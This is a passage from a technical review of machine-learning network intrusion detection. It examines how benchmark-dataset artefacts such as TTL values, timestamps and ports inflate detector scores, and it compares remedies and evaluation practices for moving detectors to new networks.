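To test how much these accidents could help, Mahoney and Chan built a detector that should not have worked. It read one byte of each packet that opened an incoming TCP connection, stored the values seen in training, and raised an alarm at any new value. Using only the third byte of the source address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official 1999 evaluation had detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms. A version that read only the TTL detected 24 attacks with 4 false alarms.

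They then mixed one hour of real traffic into each hour of the simulation by shifting the timestamps. The address version now detected nothing, and the TTL version detected 5 attacks with 43 false alarms.

Mixing works because the combined traffic contains every value that occurs in either recording. If a field has *r*<sub>S</sub> values in the simulation and *r*<sub>R</sub> in the real traffic, the number in the mixture, *r*<sub>M</sub>, satisfies

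max(*r*<sub>S</sub>, *r*<sub>R</sub>) ≤ *r*<sub>M</sub> ≤ *r*<sub>S</sub> + *r*<sub>R</sub>

The mixture has between 177 and 186 distinct TTL values, about as many as real traffic, so the simulated part can stay in.

Mahoney and Chan ran five detectors on the same mixture. SPADE looks for rare combinations of addresses and ports, PHAD and NETAD model packets, and ALAD and LERAD model whole connections. For each detected attack, they checked which field had caused the alarm and whether that field was related to the attack. An unfamiliar source address, for example, is a legitimate sign of a flood with forged addresses, but not of an attack on a public web server, which regularly receives connections from new addresses.

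| Detector | Attacks detected, simulation | of which legitimate | Attacks detected, mixed traffic | of which legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Every detector lost more than half of its detections, and the share of detections that were legitimate rose for each one. PHAD's developers left the TTL field out of this test because they already knew about the artefact. When they put the field back, mixing in real traffic removed the advantage it had given.

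Legitimate detections also fell, by about half for LERAD, so not all the lost detections were artefacts. The mixed traffic gave the detectors more opportunities to raise false alarms, while the number allowed stayed the same. It also contained some real attacks, which may have taught the detectors to treat similar ones as normal. Mahoney and Chan found 34 suspicious requests in it by hand. Their real traffic came from a single server, so the loss could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

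### Benign traffic in the newer testbeds

The makers of the newer benchmarks had more than a decade to learn from the DARPA data. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann, 2021) compared the benign traffic in UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017 and ToN-IoT with that of two working networks. One was the backbone of an Australian internet provider with mostly business customers, and the other was a faculty network at the University of Queensland. For each network, the researchers checked the operators' logs, ran their own anomaly detectors and discussed anything odd with the administrators, then chose 24 hours of traffic that appeared free of attacks.

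They compared nine features. Four describe the flows themselves: duration, bytes, average packet size, and duration divided by the number of packets. The other five are counts, such as how many source addresses contact each destination port. The comparison used box plots, cumulative curves and the Wasserstein distance,

W = ∫ |U(*x*) − V(*x*)| d*x*

where U(*x*) and V(*x*) are the shares of flows with a value of at most *x* in the two datasets. W is the area between the two curves. If every flow lasts one second in one dataset and three seconds in the other, the distance is 2.

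Averaged over all nine features, the two real networks were much closer to each other than to any testbed. CIC-IDS2017 was the closest testbed to them, and UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT were further away. Packet size differed least between the real networks and the testbeds. Some of the clearest gaps were in the two timing features and in the number of source addresses per port, which hardly varied in the testbeds. The middle half of flow durations in each real network did not overlap with the middle half in any testbed. However, when measured by Wasserstein distance, which counts all flows, the durations in CIC-IDS2017 were not unusually far from the real ones.

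Unrealistic behavior by the simulated users is only one possible explanation for the different durations. Path delays and link speeds also differ between networks, and the exporter's timeouts may too. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but any of them would affect a detector with a threshold on duration. Layeghy and colleagues did not include TTL among the nine features or test how well a detector trained on a testbed would do on the real networks.

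The testbeds also resembled one another. If benign traffic differs less between two testbeds than between a testbed and a real network, a cross-dataset test between testbeds could underestimate the false alarms on a real network. The two real networks were similar to each other, which suggests that a detector trained on one might do better on the other, but they are a small sample, both Australian and measured with the same exporter.

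### How varied is the traffic?

Robert Flood, who led the 2024 study of benchmark flaws, measured variety another way in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025). Flood compressed the fields of each flow into 16 numbers and tested how well each number predicts each of the others. The score equals the average of 1 − R² over all pairs, where R² is the share of one number's variation that the other explains. It is 0 if each number fully predicts all the others, and near 1 if the numbers are unrelated.

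The real traffic in this comparison came from MAWI, a public archive of recordings from an internet backbone between the United States and Japan.

| Traffic | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | MAWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted web | 0.143 | 0.026 | 0.195 |
| Encrypted web | 0.284 | 0.265 | 0.210 |
| Attack classes | 0 to 0.043 | 0 to 0.066 | no labels |

The encrypted web traffic in both testbeds was slightly more varied than on the backbone, so testbed traffic is not always too simple. But the unencrypted web traffic in the 2018 dataset was far too uniform, partly because a large share of its flows had exactly five forward packets. Flood would have preferred an organisation's internal traffic, which differs from backbone traffic, but could not easily obtain it.

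The attacks scored close to zero. Flooding attacks are repetitive by nature, so Flood tested whether a low score was unavoidable by staging a denial-of-service attack with 125 combinations of page size and bandwidth, which scored 0.141. A random forest that used packet sizes had an F1 of 1.0 on a flood from CIC-IDS2017, but only 0.681 on the new attack mixed into MAWI traffic. Both the attack and the background traffic had changed, so it is not clear how much each contributed to the drop.

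### Six recurring flaws

In 2024, Flood and colleagues identified six design flaws in benchmark datasets. They call the flaws "bad smells" because they are warning signs and don't prove that a dataset is useless. The thesis gives an automatic test for each.

| Flaw | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | one attack tool with fixed settings | average similarity of random pairs of flows in the same cluster |
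| Traffic collapse | an attack on a closed port, which achieves nothing | share of pairs that are almost identical, in the most uniform cluster |
| Highly dependent features | TTL in UNSW-NB15 | best F1 of a random forest with a single field |
| Unclear ground truth | background services labelled as attacks | share of flows to 14 ports that such services use |
| Wrong labels | benign flows labelled as attacks | share of flows whose four nearest neighbours mostly have another label |
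| Artificial diversity | network faults that make identical attacks look different | rate of retransmitted packets |

Flood applied the tests to seven datasets and found problems in all of them. The next table counts the attack classes that scored at least 0.95 on the single-field and near-identical-flow tests, and at least 0.20 on the two label tests. Some classes were too small to run every test on.

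| Dataset | One field is enough | Near-identical flows | Suspect labels | Background services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| ToN-IoT | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| BoT-IoT | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| CTU-13 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
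| ISCX-IDS2012 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Artificial diversity was most obvious in BoT-IoT, where more than 34% of TCP packets were retransmissions, and in CIC-IDS2017, where more than 15% were. The usual rate is below 3%. Retransmissions lengthen flows and change the gaps between packets, so some of the timing variation in these datasets comes from an overloaded or faulty testbed.

The tests are crude. Flood designed them without looking at CTU-13, then checked them on that dataset. The test for background services wrongly flagged about 20% of its flows because real malware had used the same ports. A single field with a high F1 may also be a real sign of an attack. Flood therefore inspected examples from more than 65 attack classes by hand and confirmed many of the problems. In ToN-IoT, for instance, 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class were ordinary DNS lookups.

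Two of Flood's case studies involve time. LUCID, a published detector of denial-of-service attacks, uses 100 values per flow. A random forest using three summary values, including the flow's duration, matched LUCID's accuracy on CIC-IDS2017. The attacks all requested the same default web page, so nearly all the replies had the same size, and no benign flow had a reply of that size.

The other case is CADE, a method for recognising attack types missing from the training data. Its developers had left the timestamp in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Flood's team repeated the experiment without the timestamp, on the original data and on a version with corrected labels and fields. The table shows the F1 scores.

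| Attack missing from training | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Denial of service (Hulk) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Deleting the timestamp sharply lowered two of the three scores on the original data, but on the corrected data it did not change the scores for infiltration or the denial-of-service attack. The date may have helped the detector reproduce faulty labels, which no other field could predict. A timestamp ablation on uncorrected data can therefore exaggerate how much the detector needs the date to find attacks.

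### Wrong clocks and wrong labels

Less popular datasets have these faults too. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, reviewed 89 public datasets published up to 2023 and downloaded the data to check them. Some had incorrect timestamps, attacks at times that did not match the documentation, packets out of order, or undocumented gaps in the recordings. A dataset's stated duration is often the time between the first and last packet, even if the recording stopped in between.

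Dataset makers commonly label traffic by the attacker's and victim's addresses and the time of the attack, so if the clock is off, the wrong flows get the attack label.

The attacks may be unrealistic too. *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023) cites tests in which most denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS2017 and four other datasets had little effect on sensibly hardened web servers. A server that withstands an attack may reply faster or close connections sooner, so the durations and gaps in those recordings may reflect a poorly configured server.

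### TTL on an institutional network

In *Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection by Machine Learning*, Tufan, Tezcan and Acartürk (2021) found TTL useful outside a testbed. They recorded connections from the internet to a working institution and trained detectors to recognise probes, which attackers use to find machines and services. They drew 100,000 sessions at random from about 481,000. The labels came from the firewall, the signature-based systems Snort and Suricata, and the researchers' knowledge of which machines and services existed.

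They kept the fields that four statistical tests ranked highly, dropped any that were strongly correlated with others, and used a search program to try combinations with a random forest. Thirteen fields remained, including the source TTL, the destination TTL and the duration. On UNSW-NB15, the same procedure kept the destination TTL but not the source TTL or the duration. The best detector, a convolutional neural network, had an F1 of 0.996 on the institution's traffic and 0.990 on UNSW-NB15.

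The destination TTL and the duration probably reflect whether the firewall dropped a session. It dropped 48,662 sessions, and the researchers counted all of these as probes, which is about 96% of the total. A dropped session normally gets no reply, so it has no destination TTL and lasts almost no time. A detector can do very well on these data by learning which sessions the firewall blocks, but another institution's firewall would have different rules.

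The source TTL could carry a more general signal. Some scanning tools build their own packets and must fill in every header field, so Mahoney and Chan accepted unusual header values as legitimate evidence of such probes. A tool's default starting TTL would be the same on every network unless the attacker changed it. But the TTL that arrives also depends on the distance between the scanner and the institution. In this dataset, 20 addresses started 36% of all sessions, and the random split put sessions from the same senders into both training and test sets, so the TTL could have helped the detector recognise a few busy scanners.

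Tufan and colleagues did not publish the TTL values, retrain the detector without TTL, or test it on a second network. Their result shows that a statistical procedure can select TTL on both real and testbed traffic. It is weak evidence that TTL carries a signal that would transfer to other networks, because the site's own firewall and visitors could explain the high scores at least as easily.

### Labelled traffic from working networks

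The most useful evidence would be labelled attacks and benign traffic from several working networks, recorded with the same fields. Researchers could train a detector on one network and test it on another, with and without TTL and durations. None of the studies described so far did this. Layeghy and colleagues had traffic from two working networks but no attack labels, and Tufan and colleagues had labelled traffic from only one network.

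Labeling is a large part of the difficulty. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even experts may struggle to verify whether a flow is malicious, and that nobody can be certain that real traffic contains no undetected attacks. Privacy is the other obstacle, but it is less serious for this question because replacing the addresses and deleting the payloads would leave TTL, durations and packet gaps intact.

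Results from detectors in daily use would also help, especially the number of false alarms per day and how it changes when a detector moves to a new site. The studies here contain no such figures, perhaps because few detectors have been deployed. Catillo and colleagues found little or no adoption of academic detectors in production, and Flood describes commercial use of machine-learning detectors as rare.

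## Which remedies help a detector work on a new network?

An organisation that moves a detector to a new network rarely has labelled attacks from that network, so it matters how much information about the target a remedy requires. Some remedies require none, while others require a second dataset, unlabelled target traffic or a few thousand labelled records. One requires control over how the training data are collected.

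### Deleting or blurring suspect fields

The simplest remedy is to delete fields that could identify the laboratory and retrain the detector. This needs no target data if researchers pick the fields using source data alone. Atif and Ali instead chose their final set by its score on the target data.

Beltiukov and colleagues compared deletion with two other ways of repairing training data after collection. Their password-guessing detectors had relied on TTL when trained on the first campus dataset, and on the server's TCP window when trained on a second one from more varied machines. For each dataset, the researchers tried three repairs:

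- deleting the suspect field
- adding random noise to it, of at most 1 for TTL and at most 5 for the window
- creating synthetic records by interpolating between real ones, until attacks and benign flows were equally common

The table gives the average F1 of the four models on the unfamiliar cloud network, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Repair | First dataset (suspect field: TTL) | Second dataset (suspect field: TCP window) |
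|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 (0.56 to 0.66) | 0.68 (0.61 to 0.78) |
| Delete the field | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.87) | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.91) |
| Add noise to the field | 0.67 (0.66 to 0.68) | 0.78 (0.72 to 0.83) |
| Add synthetic records | 0.61 (0.41 to 0.71) | 0.69 (0.66 to 0.75) |

Changing the TTL by 1 as noise can matter because the detectors had placed their threshold at 63, and records next to it can move to the other side. Deleting a field had the most uneven results. Without the window field, the simple neural network improved from 0.62 to 0.91, but the random forest fell from 0.69 to 0.63 and the gradient-boosted trees from 0.61 to 0.58. The tree-based models may have switched to another shortcut. The researchers repaired only one field at a time, so the experiment does not show what deleting both would have done.

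### When deletion removes real evidence

A suspect field may also contain real signs of an attack. Roy and Minu's detectors caught no DNS beacons when they had only behavioural fields, but this is weak evidence for keeping the other fields. The detectors probably caught beacons with those fields because of the attacker's address, which would be different on another network.

The flood that Scheitle and colleagues recorded in Munich is a better example of a suspect field, TTL, providing real evidence. The rate of arriving packets had no significant peak at the time, but the team noticed a sudden jump in the number of new source addresses. Nearly all the packets had one of five TTL values, which showed that the addresses were forged. Without TTL, the jump would have been much harder to explain.

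That evidence came from comparing millions of packets. None of the five values was suspicious by itself, and another flood would arrive with different ones. A detector that reads one flow record at a time cannot make this comparison, so it loses little when researchers delete the raw TTL from its input. The organisation can still store the field and run a separate check on the spread of TTL values across senders, though Scheitle and colleagues point out that a sophisticated attacker could imitate a more normal spread.

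### Replacing TTL with a hop count

Another option is to replace a suspect field with one that depends less on the site. TTL, for example, could be replaced with the estimated hop count, which engineers already use to check for forged addresses and which removes the effect of the sender's operating system.

Applied to the sample records from UNSW-NB15, this would remove most of the shortcut:

| Traffic | TTL from source / to source | Estimated hops |
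|---|---|---|
| Benign records | 31 / 29 | 1 / 3 |
| Exploit against a web server | 254 / 252 | 1 / 3 |
| Attacks with no reply | 254 / 0 | 1 / none |
| Windows Metafile exploit | 62 / 252 | 2 / 3 |

The zeros need separate treatment, because subtracting them from the smallest starting value, 32, would record a missing reply as a 32-hop path.

Replacing raw TTL values with hop counts would not help where the shortcut comes from distance. In a testbed where every machine runs Linux and the attackers are two routers further away than the users, hop counts separate the labels as well as raw TTL values do. The same may be true of Beltiukov and colleagues' campus data, where they traced the TTL shortcut to the network's flat layout.

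Hop counts also have different ranges in a testbed and on a real network. The samples above have between 1 and 3 hops, while the ten most common TTL values in Munich correspond to between 9 and 25. A detector that learned to flag anything above 3 hops would flag traffic with any of those ten values. Estimating hop counts from the TTL is usually sound, since only 1.28% of the IPv4 addresses in Munich had a TTL that was not within 32 hops of a common starting value.

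Nobody appears to have trained a detector on hop counts instead of TTL and tested it on another network. Scheitle and colleagues' measurements suggest a third kind of field, the difference between a packet's TTL and the TTL of the sender's reply to a ping. For a genuine sender, this difference should be close to zero on any network. Pinging gave a stable reference value for more than 85% of the senders that had varying TTLs and answered. The field could help expose forged addresses but not attacks from genuine ones, and it too has not been tested across datasets with a trained detector.

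Replacing a field with broader categories is not always enough either, as Hakim and colleagues found with port numbers.

### Fields an attacker cannot easily change

Fields can also be chosen by how hard they are to manipulate. In the method of elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Problem-Space Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, each field gets a score from 0 (an attacker cannot usefully change it) to 1 (easy to change). The score is the geometric mean of five parts:

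PS = (PS₁ × PS₂ × PS₃ × PS₄ × PS₅)<sup>1/5</sup>

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| PS₁ | 0 for the destination port, the protocol and the addresses of TCP flows, or if changing the field would break the attack; otherwise 1 |
| PS₂ | 1 if the field has more than 255 possible values, falling to 0.5 for a yes-or-no field and 0 for a constant |
| PS₃ | 1 minus 0.05 for each strongly correlated field, but never below 0.5 |
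| PS₄ | 1 if the attacker can set the field directly or through one related field, 0.5 if only through several, 0 if not at all |
| PS₅ | 0.5 if a change would require altering the whole flow, as for an average; otherwise 1 |

If any part is zero, the whole score is zero. If a flow's duration has four correlated fields and its other parts are 1, its score is 0.8<sup>1/5</sup>, or 0.96. An average packet gap with ten correlated fields scores (0.5 × 0.5)<sup>1/5</sup>, or 0.76. Fields that score 0.87 or higher count as easy to change, and fields that score 0 count as hard to change. In UNSW-NB15, duration and start time are both in the easy group because an attacker can change both by waiting.

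The defence is to train only on the fields that score 0, which leaves 26 of 47 fields in UNSW-NB15 and 38 of 88 in a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. With only these fields, a neural network, a convolutional network, a random forest and a support vector machine all kept an accuracy and F1 above 0.9, about the same as with every field.

Both tests used held-out flows from the same dataset, so they do not show whether the fields transfer. There is some reason to expect them to transfer badly. The destination port scores 0 because changing it would send the attack to the wrong service, so the method keeps it. However, D'hooge and colleagues found that this field alone often separates attacks from benign traffic in testbeds. elShehaby and Matrawy made the port less specific by converting it to an application, and they converted the destination address to a region. A field that only the victim's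 machine controls can also score 0, even if its value identifies the laboratory's victims, because the score measures only resistance to manipulation and not independence from the site.

### Choosing fields by their SHAP values

Kılıç and Şengül tested whether SHAP values could guide the choice of fields. They ranked the 80 fields of CIC-IDS2017 by average absolute SHAP value for a random forest and an XGBoost model. They then retrained each model on its own top 20 fields, on the 10 fields in both top 20s, and on the 30 fields in either, and tested the models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. For the random forest, 400 flows gave the same top 20 as 10,000 flows did.

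| Random forest's fields | Macro-F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|
| All 80 | 0.127 |
| Top 20 by SHAP | 0.166 |
| 10 fields in both lists | 0.165 |
| Top 20 without ports | 0.208 |
| 20 fields chosen by hand, without SHAP | 0.122 |
| Label every flow benign | 0.113 |

The best result is still poor for a detector that scored near 1 on its own dataset, but removing the ports helped it recognise some denial-of-service and password-guessing attacks. XGBoost's macro-F1 stayed between 0.114 and 0.119 with every feature set, practically the same as it would get by labelling everything benign.

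Kılıç and Şengül suggest that XGBoost failed to improve because it relies on detailed timing and rate fields, which change with the network and the way the attack is run. Its top 20 features did include packet-gap statistics and packet rates, while the random forest's were mainly packet lengths, byte counts, ports and window sizes. Retraining XGBoost without the timing fields would test this explanation, but the study did not include that experiment.

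The features in each set were chosen using only the source dataset, but the best set was chosen by its score on the target, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The score of 0.208 is the highest of several on that dataset, and there was no third dataset to confirm it. A SHAP ranking from one dataset also tends to keep shortcuts, as did the selection methods that favoured `sttl`. Ports were among the highest-ranked fields, and removing them gave the largest gain.

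### Testing each field in a second scenario

A second dataset can show which of the influential fields do harm. This is the idea behind a procedure from Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, which uses a large training set, a verification set from a different scenario that is about a tenth of the size, and a check set for the final score. The program

1. trains a model on the training set and ranks the fields by importance;
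2. deletes each of the top five fields in turn, retrains, and measures accuracy on the verification set;
3. permanently deletes the field whose removal gave the best accuracy;
4. repeats the process with the remaining fields, and finally returns the version that did best on the verification set.

With 40 fields, this takes about 200 trial retrainings. Trying every combination would take about a trillion.

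The procedure deletes one field per round, which could be a weakness when two shortcuts can substitute for each other. A program that stopped at the first round without a gain would keep both. The published algorithm continues until no fields are left, so it can still delete both if the importance ranking brings them both into the top five. Zhao and colleagues still list combinations of fields as a limitation.

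The researchers tested the method on encrypted traffic, where the task is to recognise an application, website or type of service rather than an attack. The validation and test sets came from later recordings. In the harder scenario, they also replaced the addresses and added random offsets to the TCP timestamps to imitate a move to another network. The table gives a random forest's macro-F1 in percent.

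| Dataset | Held-out training data | Later recording, before → after | Later recording with altered addresses and clocks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN traffic, 6 services | 53.9 | 22.7 → 40.1 | 11.4 → 36.4 |
| 27 phone apps, recorded a month apart | 66.5 | 54.7 → 58.9 | 17.3 → 26.5 |
| 25 phone apps, two versions of each | 70.5 | 58.7 → 58.9 | 16.6 → 28.5 |
| 120 websites | 61.4 | 59.4 → 59.4 | 9.5 → 20.5 |

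The gains were largest where the original model had depended most on addresses and clocks, but no score in the last column returned to its starting level. The program also found a previously unknown fault in the phone-app data. All the packets of a flow had the same TCP checksum, a value used to detect transmission errors, because the computers that made the recordings left its calculation to their network hardware. The apps had been recorded one after another, so the checksum helped identify the app.

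Zhao and colleagues chose the fields using one set of flows and computed the final score on another, which improves on the tests by Atif and Ali and by Kılıç and Şengül. Both sets came from the same scenario, however, so the scores do not show how the chosen fields would do in a third scenario. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using several verification sets. They also created the altered scenario by changing fields they already suspected. They left TTL unchanged, so the selection would not have removed a TTL shortcut that held throughout the recordings. For intrusion detection, the verification set would need labelled attacks from a second real or laboratory network.

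### Training with unlabelled target traffic

Unlabelled traffic is much easier to get, because the organisation only has to record its own network. Layeghy, Baktashmotlagh and Portmann (2022), in *DI-NIDS*, used it to train a detector on features that look the same on both networks. Their system has three small neural networks:

- a feature extractor, which turns the 43 fields of a flow record into 10 numbers
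- a label classifier, which uses those numbers to tell attacks from benign flows
- a domain classifier, which uses them to tell source flows from target flows

The training objective is

(1/*n*<sub>S</sub>) Σ<sub>source</sub> *L*<sub>y</sub> − λ × [(1/*n*<sub>S</sub>) Σ<sub>source</sub> *L*<sub>D</sub> + (1/*n*<sub>T</sub>) Σ<sub>target</sub> *L*<sub>D</sub>]

*L*<sub>y</sub> is the label classifier's error on a flow, *L*<sub>D</sub> is the domain classifier's error, *n*<sub>S</sub> and *n*<sub>T</sub> are the numbers of source and target flows, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. Only source flows need labels. Training adjusts the extractor and the label classifier to make the expression small, which requires a low label error and a high domain error. The domain classifier learns to reduce its own error at the same time, so the extractor has to keep removing information that reveals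 which dataset a flow came from.

Domain-adversarial training should remove information such as TTL. If source flows have TTL values of 31 and 254 and target flows have values between 39 and 119, any extracted feature that preserves TTL lets the domain classifier easily identify which dataset a flow came from. The extractor succeeds when the domain classifier can do no better than assign each dataset a probability of one half.

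A one-class support vector machine (SVM) then learns the normal range of the 10 numbers and flags flows outside it. Layeghy and colleagues tested the system on the second NetFlow version of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The table gives F1 in percent. The last two rows are calculated from the share of attacks.

| Detector | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → UNSW-NB15 | UNSW-NB15 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
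| Neural network without the domain classifier | 3.09 | 30.79 |
| Neural network with the domain classifier | 17.31 | 61.94 |
| One-class SVM on the original fields | 86.15 | 15.74 |
| DI-NIDS (extractor and one-class SVM) | 85.79 | 93.29 |
| Flag everything, F1 for attacks | 7.65 | 21.35 |
| Pass everything, F1 for benign flows | 98.0 | 93.6 |

Comparing the first two rows best isolates the effect of the objective, because the neural networks differ only in the domain classifier. Adding the classifier improved the score in both directions, though 17.31% is still very low.

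The much higher scores of the full system are hard to interpret, because Layeghy and colleagues do not state whether F1 refers to attacks or benign flows. The gain is very large if it refers to attacks, but if it refers to benign flows, the system did no better than one that never raises an alarm. The same-dataset scores suggest the second reading, since DI-NIDS scored 98.68% on UNSW-NB15 and 93.23% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, very close to the benign F1 of 98.0% and 93.6% that labelling every flow benign would give. Recall and the false positive rate would show which reading is right, but the comparison gives only F1.

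The objective also limits how well a detector can do when the networks have different shares of attacks. If the 10 numbers have exactly the same distribution on both networks, a detector that uses them flags the same share of flows on both. A perfect detector for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 flags about 12% of flows, so it would also flag about 12% in UNSW-NB15, where only 4% are attacks. Even if it caught all the attacks, two out of three alarms would be false and its F1 for attacks would be 0.50.

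Later work has tested related ideas on other kinds of change. *Improving Intrusion Detection with Domain-Invariant Representation Learning in Latent Space* (2023) adds varying amounts of data from a second domain, up to 50%, to the training set. In one experiment, the two domains are a denial-of-service attack called GoldenEye and botnet traffic, both from the Canadian institute's data, so the attack changes rather than the network.

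*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a method for adapting a detector to traffic that changes over time. The detector labels new flows itself according to how closely they resemble normal traffic. When a statistical test finds that the traffic has changed, the method trains a new model on a selection of old and new flows while preserving the similarities between flows that the old model learned. On three datasets, its F1 was up to 11.72% higher than that of an earlier method that needed manual labels.

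Retraining a detector on its own labels is riskier after a move to another network. On the target network, Atif and Ali's detector without TTL flagged benign flows far more often than attacks, so retraining it on its own labels would have reinforced its mistakes. Mousavipour and colleagues start from a model trained on earlier traffic from the same dataset, so its first labels are more likely to be right.

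### Retraining with labelled target records

Hakim and colleagues measured how much a small labelled sample from the target network helps. They split their sample of the Gotham dataset in half, one half for retraining and one for testing, and gave their detectors 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the retraining half. The three neural networks trained for five more rounds on the new records alone, at a tenth of the original learning rate, but the decision tree was retrained from scratch on its original training data plus the new records.

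| Detector | F1 without target data | Effect of target data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | no gain up to 10%, then 0.638 at 25% |
| LSTM | about 0.28 | 0.585 at 5%, then a decline to 0.429 at 25% |
| Simple neural network | 0.264 | little change below 10%, then 0.289 at 25% |
| Convolutional network | about 0.19 | no gain at any size |

The different procedures may explain some of the differences between the tree and the networks. The tree's original training data contained about 210,000 records, so the 14,805 records in the 25% sample made up less than 7% of its new training data. A sample of 2,961 records, the size at which the LSTM did best, made up 1.4%. Giving the target records more weight might have helped the tree with fewer of them, but Hakim and colleagues did not try this. They also did not train a detector on the target records alone, so it is unclear how much the source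 data contributed.

Even the smaller of these samples would take a lot of work to label. About one in ten records in the Gotham sample was an attack, so 2,961 records contain roughly 300 attacks. On a network where one flow in 1,000 is an attack, an organisation would have to search about 300,000 flows to find that many. The experiment also used single-packet records without time-dependent features, so it did not test whether a few target flows can correct a TTL or duration threshold.

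### Letting the detector's mistakes guide data collection

Beltiukov and colleagues changed the training data instead of the fields or the model. Their platform, netUnicorn, lets researchers describe an experiment in a short program and run it on many machines at once, so repeating a recording with different settings takes little work. The two redesigns described earlier added about 10 and 20 lines to an 80-line program.

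In each round, the researchers train a detector, approximate it with a small decision tree, look for a question near the top of the tree that has no plausible connection with the attack, and change the recording so that this question no longer separates the labels. The first round exposed the TTL shortcut, and the second exposed the shortcut based on the server's TCP window. In the first round, SHAP and LIME also ranked TTL as the most important field in all 100 flows the researchers examined.

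The third tree no longer had an obvious shortcut. Its most important fields were the average size of the data segments sent to the server and the variation in packet sizes, which plausibly distinguish repetitive password guesses from ordinary use. F1 fell from 1.0 for all four models to between 0.88 and 0.97 on the campus network, and rose to between 0.92 and 0.95 on the cloud network. The lower campus scores were a more accurate forecast of performance on the cloud network because the task had become about as hard on both networks.

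This remedy reached the highest scores of any in a clear test on another network, but its design wasn't entirely independent of that network. The researchers judged the window field to be a shortcut partly because the detectors were still doing badly on the cloud network. But they found both shortcuts by reading the trees, and they did not train on cloud traffic. They then added traffic between campus machines and a cloud server to the training data, which raised the four cloud scores slightly, to between 0.95 and 0.97.

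The method also depends on someone recognising a shortcut, and Beltiukov and colleagues caution that a dataset without obvious shortcuts may still contain hidden ones. It suits attacks that researchers can stage themselves, but realistic benign traffic for a large organisation is harder to produce. So in a demonstration with a more complex attack, the team combined staged attacks with real traffic from the university's border router. This could introduce a new shortcut, because the attacks and the benign traffic would again come from different machines.

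## How should a detector be tested before it is moved?

On a new network, a detector encounters different machines, later traffic and attacks that were missing from its training data. Randomly splitting one recording into training and test sets tests none of these changes. Introducing them one at a time helps identify which change lowered the score.

### Holding out whole attack campaigns

A random split can put flows from one attack session in both the training and test sets. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (João Campos, University of Coimbra, November 2026) measured how much this inflates scores. Campos first followed the usual practice of a random 70/30 split, using CIC-IDS2017, and a random forest reached an F1 of 0.997 at telling attacks from benign flows.

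Campos then held out each attack campaign (one run of an attack) in turn, trained the detectors on the rest, and had them classify the one left out. The table gives the range of F1 across four tree depths. The baseline column is calculated from the published flow counts.

| Dataset | Random forest | XGBoost | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.289 to 0.519 | 0.577 to 0.596 | 0.33 |
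| CIC-IDS2017 with corrected labels and flows | 0.797 to 0.905 | 0.863 to 0.949 | 0.39 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.665 to 0.767 | 0.466 to 0.580 | 0.73 |

Campos compares scores of 0.997 and 0.596, but they come from different models, and the later experiments also trained on fewer benign flows. The random forest alone still fell from 0.997 to 0.519 at best. Faulty data explain part of this drop, since scores on the corrected dataset were much higher. However, the corrected dataset also left out failed attacks, which may have made the task easier.

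Public datasets rarely identify campaigns, so Campos often had to use recording days instead. Some held-out campaigns used a different tool from those in the training data, so the test changes both the session and the tool. Campos could not use the converted NetFlow datasets because the files did not preserve the time boundaries the method needs. The third NetFlow version includes start times, which should solve this problem.

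Testing on held-out campaigns does not expose a shortcut that all the campaigns share. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest still had 99.3% balanced accuracy under the stricter test. Campos deleted `ct_state_ttl` but does not list `sttl` or `dttl` among the deleted fields, so the TTL shortcut may explain this score. Roy and Minu's capture-separated splits had the same limitation with timestamps.

Campos also found that overall scores can hide near-total failure on one attack type. An XGBoost model that sorted CSE-CIC-IDS2018 flows into all the attack types recognised 0.2% of the distributed denial-of-service flows. A separate model for that attack alone recognised 68.4%, although only half of its alarms were correct. A test should therefore report recall for every attack type.

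### Later traffic from the same network

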